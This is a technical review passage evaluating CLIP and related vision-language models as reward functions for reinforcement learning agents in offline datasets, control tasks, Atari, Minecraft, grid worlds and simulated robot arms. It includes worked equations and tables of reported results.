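In offline training, CLIP assigns rewards only to recorded frames, so its mistakes about poses that no recording contains have no effect. Online training, by contrast, steers the agent toward poses that CLIP overrates.

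Once the Decision Transformer controls the robot, CLIP has to score new frames. But a wrong score at that stage only changes the remaining target return. The network is no longer being trained, so it cannot learn to get more reward from CLIP's errors.

Many offline algorithms have a further safeguard. They penalise actions that lead away from the recorded data, because they cannot estimate what would happen there. Li and colleagues show that, with a strong enough penalty, such an algorithm approximately solves the problem

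$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \leq 0 .$$

Here $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint limits the policy to recorded pairs. If every policy that satisfies the constraint does well at the real task, the reward hardly matters. If an optimal policy made all the recordings, any reward works. The Decision Transformer has no such constraint, but copying recorded actions probably has a similar effect. The kitchen recordings already averaged 81% of expert return, so even a poor reward could do only limited harm.

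The reward matters more when the recordings contain many different behaviours. In one dataset that Shin and colleagues tested, a ball moves between random places in a maze, but the task is to reach one particular place. The algorithm scored 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with all rewards set to zero. Recordings that mix several kitchen tasks, with a reward for just one of them, would therefore have tested similarity scores more strictly.

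Recent experiments with real robots confirm that the choice of reward can decide how well a policy learns from recorded data. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) labelled the same 150 demonstrations of three tabletop tasks with four different reward models and trained the same algorithm on each version. Success ranged from 16.7% to 83.3%, with 30 trials per model. *Dream2Reward* (2026) used both demonstrations and a policy's own attempts, some of them failures. Three reward models led to success rates of 22.5%, 28% and 34.5%, compared with 17% for behaviour cloning. None of these rewards was a raw CLIP similarity. Researchers still score recordings and learn from them, but with models trained to judge robot behaviour.

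A test can include situations that the recorded training data lack. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) scored the images in expert demonstrations by their CLIP similarity to a written instruction, then trained a Decision Transformer on the resulting returns. In one of the games, the agent had to collect a coin that was always at the far right during training but was placed randomly in the test. An agent that only copies the demonstrations may learn to run to the right. The similarity scores could signal to the agent during the test that it was getting closer to the coin, though they weren't needed to separate successes from failures, since all the demonstrations were good.

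Kim and colleagues report that their agents performed better under such changes than a policy that received only the text. They also warn that CLIP's rewards can be misleading because game images differ from the pictures CLIP was trained on. Retraining CLIP on the demonstrations improved performance in the changed environments, but the reward was no longer zero-shot.

### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

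In an appendix, Cui and colleagues used the similarity scores less directly, through a method called T-REX. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX to learn a reward from imperfect attempts that someone has ranked from worst to best. A network $\hat r$ gives each state a reward, and training adjusts it so that better attempts receive higher totals. In the standard formula, which Shin and colleagues also use, the predicted probability that attempt $j$ is better than attempt $i$ is

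$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}} ,$$

where $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the two attempts. In practice, as *TROFI* (2025) describes, the network trains on pieces of attempts, and each piece takes its rank from the whole attempt. T-REX can yield policies better than any of the examples, because the network may learn what separates good attempts from bad ones and extend the pattern.

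Cui and colleagues ranked the attempts by their total similarity scores instead of using a human ranking. This may make the method less sensitive to single misjudged frames, since only the order of the totals matters. They then checked how often the learned reward ranked two segments of attempts in the same order as the simulator's true reward, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Task | CLIP | ResNet50 | MoCo |
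|---|---|---|---|
| Knob 2 | 72.20% | 71.71% | 69.51% |
| Knob 3 | 80.49% | 76.10% | 69.51% |
| Left hinged door | 76.34% | 76.34% | 78.05% |
| Right hinged door | 71.71% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| Sliding door | 80.49% | 86.34% | 84.88% |
| Microwave | 86.34% | 84.88% | 85.12% |

The rankings clearly contain information about progress, but CLIP has no real advantage. Its average accuracy is 77.9%, compared with 77.8% for ResNet50 and 76.5% for MoCo. All three encoders have the same accuracy on the right hinged door, perhaps because the reward networks picked up the same simple cue. These figures are maximum accuracies, so typical ones were presumably lower.

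Cui and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train policies online with a policy gradient algorithm, which learns from the agent's own new attempts. The policies beat behaviour cloning in two of five tasks (the accuracy results cover six), although the predicted returns had correlated well with the true ones in four of the five.

This pattern may arise because the reward works on recordings but fails once the agent explores. Another possible explanation is that behaviour cloning could copy the experts' recorded actions, while the T-REX agents had to discover the movements themselves, which is harder even with a perfect reward. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the paper doesn't report policy gradient agents trained on the hand-coded reward for comparison.

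The later *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) also learns a reward from comparisons, but has a vision-language model make them. It trains a reward network on these preferences and uses the network to label imperfect recordings for offline learning. The paper applies the method to a real robot that helps a person get dressed.

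## Training agents on simple control tasks and game screens

Simple control tasks are useful for finding scoring errors that an agent can encounter while learning online, because one number, such as the angle of a pole, describes most of what matters. Researchers can plot the CLIP reward against that number before training, then check whether an agent trained on the reward reaches the right value.

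### The double inverted pendulum

In this simulated task, a cart slides along a rail carrying two rods, one hinged on top of the other. The agent has to move the cart so that both rods stay upright. Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained an agent on it with their base reward, which uses unmodified CLIP. In their plot, this reward rose as the rods approached the upright position from either side.

For comparison, they trained another agent on the hand-coded reward

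$$r = \text{alive bonus} - \text{distance penalty} - \text{velocity penalty},$$

though they don't give the size of each term. In the standard version of the task, the alive bonus is a fixed amount for every step before the pendulum falls. The distance penalty grows as the tip of the upper rod moves away from its highest point, and the velocity penalty grows as the hinges turn faster. On average over three seeds (training runs with different random numbers), the agent with the CLIP reward did slightly better.

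Mahmoudieh and colleagues write that CLIP won "by chance", but they also suggest that the hand-coded reward did worse because it was meant for agents that receive the true state and nobody had tuned it for an agent that learns from images. A poorly tuned reward would put CLIP ahead in most repetitions and luck would not, but three seeds are too few to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the result isn't evidence that CLIP describes the task better than the hand-coded reward does.

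The CLIP agent could also have benefited from early endings, as in the usual version of CartPole. The standard pendulum episode stops when the pendulum falls, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues don't mention removing this rule. Because CLIP's scores are usually positive, keeping the pendulum up for longer would usually earn the agent more total reward.

Their experiment with a curiosity reward, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, is weak evidence against this explanation. That reward is never negative either, yet the agent trained on it had some trouble learning the task. But the curiosity reward is higher for wild swinging, which could also explain the trouble. A constant reward would have been a better test.

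### Goal-baseline regularization

Rocamonde and colleagues used two other control tasks, CartPole and MountainCar. In MountainCar, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. They tested the raw similarity reward and a correction they call goal-baseline regularization. For the correction, the user supplies a second text describing the scene without the goal.

For CartPole, the goal text was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" and the baseline text was "pole and cart". For MountainCar, the goal text was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" and the baseline text was "a car in the mountain". These were the first prompts Rocamonde and colleagues tried.

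Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be CLIP's embeddings of the goal text, the baseline text and the current picture, each scaled to length 1. Let $L$ be the straight line through $g$ and $b$, and $\text{proj}_L\, s$ the point on that line closest to $s$. The regularized reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \big\lVert \alpha\, \text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\, s - g \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$ the projection drops out. Because $s$ and $g$ have length 1, what remains is the plain cosine similarity:

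$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s - g \rVert^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 2\, s \cdot g + 1) = s \cdot g = \cos(s, g).$$

For other values of $\alpha$, it helps to split the distance from $s$ to $g$ into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. The reward then becomes

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \text{proj}_L\, s - g \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} (1-\alpha)^2 \lVert s - \text{proj}_L\, s \rVert^2 .$$

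Raising $\alpha$ shrinks only the last term, which measures how far the picture lies from the line. At $\alpha = 1$ that term disappears.

Here is an invented example with three-number embeddings. Suppose the first number stands for "a car and a mountain", the second for how high up the car is, and the third for something neither text mentions, such as the amount of empty sky. Let the baseline be $b = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and the goal $g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. A picture of the car at the peak, with a lot of sky, has the embedding $(0.48, 0.6, 0.64)$. A picture of the car halfway up has the embedding $(0.96, 0, 0.28)$. The rewards are:

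| Strength | Car at the peak | Car halfway up |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.744 | 0.768 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.936 | 0.807 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1.000 | 0.820 |

The raw similarity reward is higher when the car is halfway up the mountain than when it is at the peak, because the sky in the peak image lowers the score. With regularization, the car gets a higher reward at the peak.

A picture's position along the line depends only on $s \cdot g - s \cdot b$, which is how much better it matches the goal text than the baseline text. Full regularization therefore ranks pictures by this difference, as long as none of them lies beyond the goal. The text version of delta similarity works in much the same way, subtracting the match with the opposite instruction.

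The correction can also remove too much. At $\alpha = 1$, a picture with the embedding $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$ would get the full reward of 1, although its negative first number means it probably doesn't show a car on a mountain. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant, so they tune $\alpha$. They found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

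### CartPole and MountainCar

For every regularization strength $\alpha$, the CartPole reward is highest when the pole is upright, and regularization has little effect on the curve of reward against pole angle. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. Training lasted 3 million steps, or 15,000 episodes of 200 steps each. The agent reached a 100% success rate for most values of $\alpha$.

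MountainCar is harder because the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag. The car has to back up the opposite slope first and rock back and forth until it is fast enough. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the car's horizontal position, with the goal at about 0.5. With the simulator's original drawing, the reward was highest near the goal but poorly shaped elsewhere, and they could not train an agent successfully. An agent that starts in the valley needs the reward to rise along the way, because it can't learn from a high reward it has never received.

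They then gave the mountain and the car more realistic textures, so that the image looked more like a car on a mountain. With regularization, this produced a well-shaped reward curve, which at high values of $\alpha$ resembled the profile of the hill. That shape suits the task because the reward also rises on the opposite slope, which the car has to climb to gain speed. Training now succeeded in 100% of attempts for most values of $\alpha$.

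Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP rewards are useful only if the picture is realistic enough for CLIP to interpret. The MountainCar comparison and their later test of new textures on the kneeling humanoid support this. CartPole fits this conclusion less well. Its standard picture is a plain box with a stick on a white background, hardly more realistic than the original MountainCar, yet CLIP scored it well without new textures. Perhaps CLIP can detect the tilt of a large stick more easily than the position of a small car. Realism may matter, but we can't tell from these two drawings how much is needed.

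The results are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state which CLIP model scored these two tasks or how many training runs the success rates cover. The choice of model could matter a great deal, since the humanoid learned to kneel only with rewards from the largest of four models.

Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early endings and write that the agent instead receives a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive reward for reaching the flag. This presumably describes the true reward they used to evaluate the agents. If they also added it to the CLIP reward during training, the experiments would not test CLIP alone.

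The car also stays at the flag once it gets there, so its later actions don't affect its return. This rule uses the goal's position from the simulator. It probably helps the agent, because a car that reaches the flag gets CLIP's high score for every remaining step without having to hold its position.

### EPIC distance

Training an agent for every candidate reward is expensive, so Rocamonde and colleagues also compared rewards directly with EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), an existing measure of how far two reward functions disagree. It is designed to ignore differences that do not change which policy is best. For rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ it is

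$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \rho\big(C(R_1),\, C(R_2)\big)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation over a chosen distribution of situations. $C$ puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, a, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big].$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ an action and $s'$ the next state, and the capital letters are random states and actions to average over. If the reward depends only on the state reached, as a CLIP score does, most of this cancels:

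$$C(R)(s') = R(s') + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[R] = R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R].$$

Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so for goal tasks the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the true 0-or-1 reward. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation.

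A low EPIC distance means that the reward separates goal states from other states, but not that an agent can easily learn from it. Take five equally likely positions from the valley floor to the flag, with a true reward of $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$. A hypothetical reward that climbs steadily, $(0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1)$, has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward and a distance of 0.38. Another, $(0.3, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, has a correlation of 0.95 and a distance of 0.15, but an agent in the valley would lose reward as soon as it moved toward the flag. The original MountainCar drawing led to a similar problem, with a reward that peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped on the way there.

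Rocamonde and colleagues describe the correlation between the CLIP reward and the true reward as high in their control tasks but don't report its value. Their more detailed EPIC results come from the kneeling humanoid task, for which one of them labelled pictures as kneeling or not kneeling. The distance between these labels and the CLIP reward fell smoothly as the CLIP models got larger. Over two seeds, the trained agents succeeded 0% of the time with each of the three smaller models and 100% of the time with the largest. EPIC distance ranked the models sensibly, but a user couldn't have predicted from it the model size at which training would start to work.

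The pictures also came from a single training run with the largest model. EPIC distance depends on the states it covers, and this set may leave out poses that the smaller models would have scored too highly and that agents trained on those models' rewards would have found.

Regularization reduced the EPIC distance for kneeling at every model size, especially for the small models. It did not improve results on the three humanoid tasks where the largest model had failed or only partly succeeded (crossed arms, hands on hips and standing on one leg). A strength of 0.2 gave about the same results as no regularization, and higher strengths made the agents worse.

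### Language rewards for Atari before CLIP

Before CLIP, researchers rewarded agents for following written instructions in Atari games, using models trained for the purpose. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017) focuses mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders and jump over gaps before earning any points. The paper's standard agent still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames.

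They trained two networks, one for pairs of consecutive frames and one for sentences, so that the dot product of the embeddings was positive when the sentence described the frames and negative when it did not. They chose the dot product over cosine similarity because several sentences can be true of the same picture, and cosine similarity would lower the score for one sentence when others also applied. They trained on 15,000 frames from their own playthroughs, which they labelled with a program that located the objects on the screen. The labels therefore required much of the hand-coding that a language reward is supposed to avoid.

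During play, the agent worked through a list of instructions such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key". When the dot product for the current instruction turned positive, the agent received a small extra reward and moved on to the next one. It therefore could not keep collecting reward by staying in place, as an agent with a raw similarity reward can. After 10 million frames it scored 500 points, compared with at most 76.4 for the seven other methods. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500.

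Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their agent received instructions. Those instructions amount to a walkthrough of the level, and the frame network had trained on the same rooms. In a separate test, the network still recognised completed instructions in a room left out of its training data.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same game, but their reward model compared the instruction with how often the agent had used each action, without using the screen image. For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", a history with many jumps and moves to the left scores high. They trained the model on data from 2,708 three-second clips of people playing, for which paid workers wrote instructions.

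The model's output is $\phi$, the probability that the actions fit the instruction minus the probability that they don't. The extra reward at time $t$ is the change in this output,

$$R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\, \phi_t - \phi_{t-1},$$

which Goyal and colleagues add to the true reward for finishing the task. With $\gamma$ close to 1, these rewards add up over an episode to roughly the last value of $\phi$ minus the first. They can speed up learning or slow it down, but they don't change which policy is best. A raw CLIP reward lacks this protection because it replaces the true reward, and the agent collects the score itself at every step.

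On 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the language reward completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 without it. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in one.

Searches found no controlled trial of unmodified CLIP as the reward in an Atari game, and the MountainCar result can't substitute for one. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), which used unmodified CLIP to train a single agent for thousands of written goals, lists earlier work with pretrained reward models. The only one listed for Atari is VIPER, which gets its reward from a video prediction model rather than CLIP.

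### Minecraft and grid worlds

The closest available test on a well-known video game is in Minecraft. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced a large set of Minecraft tasks and a reward model called MineCLIP, which starts from CLIP's weights and trains further on 640,000 pairs of video clips and transcripts from YouTube. MineCLIP scores the last 16 frames together. One version takes account of their order and another averages them. For comparison, *MineDojo* also trained agents on the scores of unmodified CLIP. These are the average success rates over three seeds, with 200 test episodes each:

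| Task | Unmodified CLIP | MineCLIP, ordered | MineCLIP, averaged | Hand-coded reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 0.0% | 64.5% | 6.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt cow | 0.0% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear sheep | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt sheep | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight spider | 0.0% | 80.5% | 60.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
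| Fight zombie | 0.0% | 47.3% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight pigman | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight enderman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Find Nether portal | 26.3% | 37.4% | 89.8% | – | – |
| Find ocean | 9.9% | 33.4% | 54.3% | – | – |
| Dig hole | 0.0% | 91.6% | 88.1% | – | – |
| Lay carpet | 0.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% | – | – |

Unmodified CLIP failed completely on the eight tasks with a precise success condition. Its failure is most telling on the spider task, where an agent rewarded only for success won nearly half its fights. *MineDojo* concludes that CLIP's signals were misleading and worse than no guidance, probably because Minecraft's creatures look different from real animals. In these eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents with the ordered version also received a reward for success. The paper doesn't make clear whether the CLIP agents did. If they didn't, their job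 was harder than that of the agents rewarded only for success.

CLIP had partial success on two tasks, finding a portal and finding an ocean, but an agent may sometimes complete these just by wandering. The spread between seeds was larger than the average on both, and there is no random agent for comparison.

The averaged version of MineCLIP almost never succeeded on the four animal tasks, even though it had also trained on Minecraft videos, so the look of the creatures can't be the whole explanation. Knowing the order of events apparently helps in judging whether a player is milking a cow, and a reward based on single frames ignores that order. CLIP can also recognise a good deal in other games. *CLIP meets GamePhysics* (2022) used it without retraining to search 6,192 gameplay videos from eight games for videos matching written descriptions of bugs. The program returned five videos per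 query and had an average accuracy of 66.24%, but no agent was trying to raise CLIP's scores.

The Minecraft experiments also compare how well a model recognises success with how well it works as a reward. For each of the last four tasks in the table, human judges collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts, and *MineDojo* tested whether the models could tell them apart, using the F1 score. This combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes found. CLIP scored 98.4 out of 100 for finding an ocean and 80.6 for digging a hole, but agents trained with it as a reward succeeded at those tasks 9.9% and 0% of the time. For the portal and the carpet, CLIP scored 48.7 and 54.1, below the 66.7 that comes from calling every attempt a success.

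*MineDojo* used MineCLIP to classify the trained agents' attempts at these four tasks as successes or failures. MineCLIP's classifications had matched those of the human judges almost perfectly, but that comparison used attempts the judges had selected. An agent trained on MineCLIP's scores might learn to score highly without doing the task, so the very high figures for digging and carpet-laying may be too favourable.

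Retraining on game footage doesn't rule out such behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) trained agents with the published MineCLIP. One agent, which was supposed to hunt a chicken, tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because this earned it a high reward. The paper's own model also considers how large the target appears on the screen, so the reward increases as the agent gets closer.

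Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, tested a CLIP reward with goal-baseline regularization on three tasks in MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent is a triangle and the doors and goals are coloured squares. The agent has to find keys, unlock doors and reach a room or an object. It made no progress on any of the three tasks. Castanver and colleagues suggest that the pictures are too abstract for CLIP and that the tasks require spatial reasoning.

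The goal texts may also have contributed. One describes an agent that has moved the ball, picked up the key, opened the door and entered the goal room, but a single picture can't show most of that history. The baseline text described failure, with the agent far from the goal and without a key, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues had used neutral descriptions of the scene. On two of the three tasks, the other baseline methods made no progress either, so CLIP's failure there is little evidence about CLIP in particular.

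The method that solved all three tasks was a reward program written by the language model GPT-4o, which divided each task into stages and rewarded the agent for completing them. In the key-and-door task, the agent received 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. The program checked for these events in the simulator's true state, so it was in effect a hand-coded reward, except that a language model wrote the code.

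## Training robot arms on CLIP rewards and on hand-coded rewards

Most robot arm tasks involve a relation between two objects, such as one block resting on another, rather than a property of a single object, such as the angle of a pole or the position of a car. CLIP is poor at judging these relations. Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained simulated arms online on three relational tasks, using rewards from unmodified CLIP, rewards from a retrained CLIP, and hand-coded rewards. Unmodified CLIP failed on all three. The retrained version did as well as the hand-coded rewards but needed a good deal of preparation for the particular scene.

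### The tasks and their hand-coded rewards

One task uses a simulated Sawyer arm with two pucks, and the other two use a simulated Fetch robot with two blocks.

| Task | Robot | Goal sentence for CLIP | The hand-coded reward is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Sawyer | "an image of a yellow object close to a blue object" | the centres of the pucks are closer than a threshold |
| Stacking | Fetch | "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block" | the yellow block is within a horizontal and a vertical threshold of the red one |
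| Placing | Fetch | "an image of a yellow block on the right of a red block" | the yellow block is correctly placed to the right of the red one |

The hand-coded reward is 0 at all other timesteps. An agent trained on it learns nothing about the goal until it reaches the goal once by chance, so these tasks must be easy enough for that to happen. Chance success is more likely because the setup is planar and, in the Fetch tasks, each block's starting position varies by only one block width. Fetch episodes end early if a block falls off the table.

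The learning algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Mahmoudieh and colleagues averaged the results over three seeds for each task.

### VICE and curiosity

They also trained agents on two other rewards that don't come from CLIP. One is based on VICE, a method for learning a reward from pictures of the finished task. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, start from a collection of success examples. They train a classifier $D$ to tell these from the situations that the current policy reaches, improve the policy with the reward

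$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D),$$

and repeat. If the agent finds a wrong situation that the classifier takes for a success, that situation becomes a negative example in the next round. A fixed CLIP reward has no such way of correcting its errors.

Repeating the training made a large difference in one of Fu and colleagues' tests, where a simulated arm had to push a cylinder to a goal position, partly from camera images. The cylinder ended up 0.09 from the goal on average with VICE, and 0.25 with a classifier trained only once, on negatives from a random policy. The true 0-or-1 reward led to a distance of 0.17. VICE did better because its reward also rises as the cylinder nears the goal, but it used 10,000 success examples for this one task.

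Mahmoudieh and colleagues used a simpler version of VICE. Their classifier learns from goal images and images of other arrangements, and they convert its output to a reward of 1 or 0, which removes the gradual rise in reward that helped VICE in the cylinder task. They don't say how many goal images they used or whether they kept adding negatives from the current policy. They therefore compared against a plainer reward than VICE at its best, though it still needs someone to supply images of the finished task.

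The curiosity reward uses no goal at all. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a network predicts the features of the next camera frame, and the agent's reward is the prediction error,

$$r_t \propto \lVert \hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\phi_{t+1}$ stands for the actual features and $\hat\phi_{t+1}$ for the predicted ones. This can work well in video games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including Atari games, and found that it often agreed closely with the games' own rewards. A player who keeps seeing new things in a game is usually getting further in it.

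The curiosity agent of Mahmoudieh and colleagues was rewarded for novelty, which has little to do with the goal on a table with two objects. It learned to push the pucks together but then began to separate them again, perhaps because collisions stopped being rewarding once the network had learned to predict them. It never learned stacking or placing. Pushing is the weakest test of the three, because the agent's temporary success shows that an arm can bring two pucks together without any information about the goal.

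### Why the raw reward failed

The reward from unmodified CLIP had worked on the double inverted pendulum, but it failed at pushing, stacking and placing.

The main explanation Mahmoudieh and colleagues give is a series of frames in which CLIP's score dips just as a blue object comes closest to a yellow one. They write that they saw the same weakness in many other examples. The hand-coded measure counts a push as successful only if the remaining gap is below the threshold, so an agent could have failed the task after doing most of the pushing. The paper doesn't describe what the failed agents did, so it's unclear whether this happened.

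They don't explain the dip itself. Two touching pucks may look more like one two-coloured object than two separate ones, or the arm may cover part of them in the last frame. Confusing the word order can't cause the dip, because "a yellow object close to a blue object" means the same with the colours swapped.

Word order matters in stacking and placing tasks. If the goal is a yellow block on a red one, a red block on a yellow one is a failure, and so is a yellow block to the left of a red one. All three arrangements contain the same two blocks. If CLIP's score mostly reflects whether the picture contains the objects named in the sentence, it is already high at the start of the episode and hardly depends on where the blocks are.

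Later tests of CLIP support this explanation. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports CLIP's scores on three benchmarks in which a model must choose the caption with the right spatial relation. CLIP scored 0.31 on What'sUp, where guessing among four captions would give 0.25, and 0.47 on both COCO-Spatial and GQA-Spatial, where guessing between two would give 0.5.

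Part of the problem lies in the text encoder. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed either a colour or a spatial relation (for example, "on" to "beneath") in captions of real photographs. The embeddings of the original and altered captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.943 when the colour changed and 0.992 when the relation changed.

A cosine of 0.992 doesn't by itself make a reward useless. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are two text embeddings of length 1 with that cosine, the distance between them is

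$$\lVert t_1 - t_2 \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.992} \approx 0.126 ,$$

so their scores for the same picture can differ by up to 0.126. That would be plenty for a reward if the difference consistently reflected the relation.

Garg and Shani trained a simple classifier to read the relation from CLIP's embeddings of the original captions, then applied it to captions in which the relation had been changed. It identified the new relation, one of 16 options, about 13% of the time. A classifier given only word counts was correct about 43% of the time, and one given CLIP's internal representation of the relation word was correct about 99% of the time. CLIP's text encoder therefore processes a relation word such as "beneath" but loses most of that information when it compresses the caption into one vector.

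These captions had up to five sentences, which makes it easier for CLIP to lose a single changed word. When the captions were cut down to the changed sentence, making them more like the robot's goal sentences, CLIP kept about half of the information that word counts give about the relation and nearly all of the information they give about colour. The experiment used a different CLIP model from the one whose image encoder Mahmoudieh and colleagues name, so the exact figures may not apply to that model.

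Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is geometric and that no amount of training could remove it. They ask where the embedding of a picture with two objects should lie if it is to be as close as possible to the embeddings of both objects and far from those of all others. Under their assumptions, the answer is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1:

$$E_I(\text{yellow, red}) = \frac{E_I(\text{yellow}) + E_I(\text{red})}{\lVert E_I(\text{yellow}) + E_I(\text{red}) \rVert} .$$

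The sum is the same whichever block is on top. Kang and colleagues conclude that an embedding space scored by cosine similarity can't represent both the basic content of images and the spatial relations in them.

This argument explains well why CLIP neglects relations, since its training mostly rewards getting the content right. But it doesn't seem to prove that a reward based on such embeddings can't capture relations. It only requires a picture to score higher with the objects it shows than with others. An embedding slightly away from the sum would still meet that requirement, and could shift in one direction for yellow on red and in another for red on yellow. That small difference is enough for a reward if it is reliable. The retrained model of Mahmoudieh and colleagues also compares one image vector with one text vector, and it learned to tell these arrangements apart.

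### Finding the objects with Grad-CAM

CLIP can detect whether a picture contains a red block, and this ability can also be used to locate the block. Mahmoudieh and colleagues' solution uses CLIP to find the objects in a picture. A short program then writes captions describing how the objects are arranged, and these captions are used to retrain CLIP.

They first collect pictures of the arm and the objects in random positions while the arm moves randomly. They also need the names of the objects in the goal sentences, such as "red block" and "yellow block".

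To find each object, they use a technique from *Grad-CAM* (2016), which shows which parts of a picture contribute most to a network's score for a given concept. CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder processes the picture in layers. The last of the layers that still preserve position consists of many coarse grids, or feature maps. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at grid cell $(i, j)$ and $y$ the picture's score for "red block". Grad-CAM computes

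$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The weight $w_k$ measures how much the score would rise if map $k$ became stronger. The heatmap $H$ is then largest in the cells where the maps that matter for "red block" are active. The program takes the peak of the heatmap as the position of the block and repeats the calculation for "yellow block".

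The method needs no training on pictures of blocks, but the heatmap is coarse, and its peak may fall on the edge of a block or on something else of the same colour. Mahmoudieh and colleagues show heatmaps that pick out the right blocks, but they don't report how often the positions were correct.

### From positions to captions

The program then compares the positions with a list of rules for nine spatial relations. These are some of them, with $(x_1, y_1)$ for the position of the first object, $(x_2, y_2)$ for the second, $x$ increasing to the right and $y$ increasing upward:

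| Caption | Rule |
|---|---|
| Object 1 on the right of object 2 | $x_1 > x_2$ |
| Object 1 on top of object 2 | $\lvert x_1 - x_2 \rvert < \varepsilon_1$ and $y_2 < y_1 < y_2 + \varepsilon_2$ |
| Object 1 close to object 2 | distance between the two positions $< \varepsilon$ |
| Object 1 inside of object 2 | the same, with a much smaller $\varepsilon$ |

The remaining rules cover left of, below, in between, in front of and behind. Different relations need different camera views.

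Suppose the red block's heatmap peaks at pixel $(60, 30)$ and the yellow block's at $(64, 42)$, and the thresholds are $\varepsilon_1 = 8$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 16$. (These numbers are invented, since the paper doesn't give the thresholds.) The horizontal difference is $|64 - 60| = 4$, less than 8. The yellow block is above the red one by less than 16 pixels, because $30 < 42 < 30 + 16$. Both conditions hold, so the program writes "yellow block on top of red block".

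The rule for "on the right of" also holds for this picture, because $64 > 60$. The rules as printed overlap in many cases:

| Position of the yellow block | What the picture shows | Rules that hold |
|---|---|---|
| $(64, 42)$ | stacked on the red block | on top of, on the right of |
| $(95, 30)$ | on the table to the right | on the right of |
| $(62, 70)$ | held high above the red block | on the right of |

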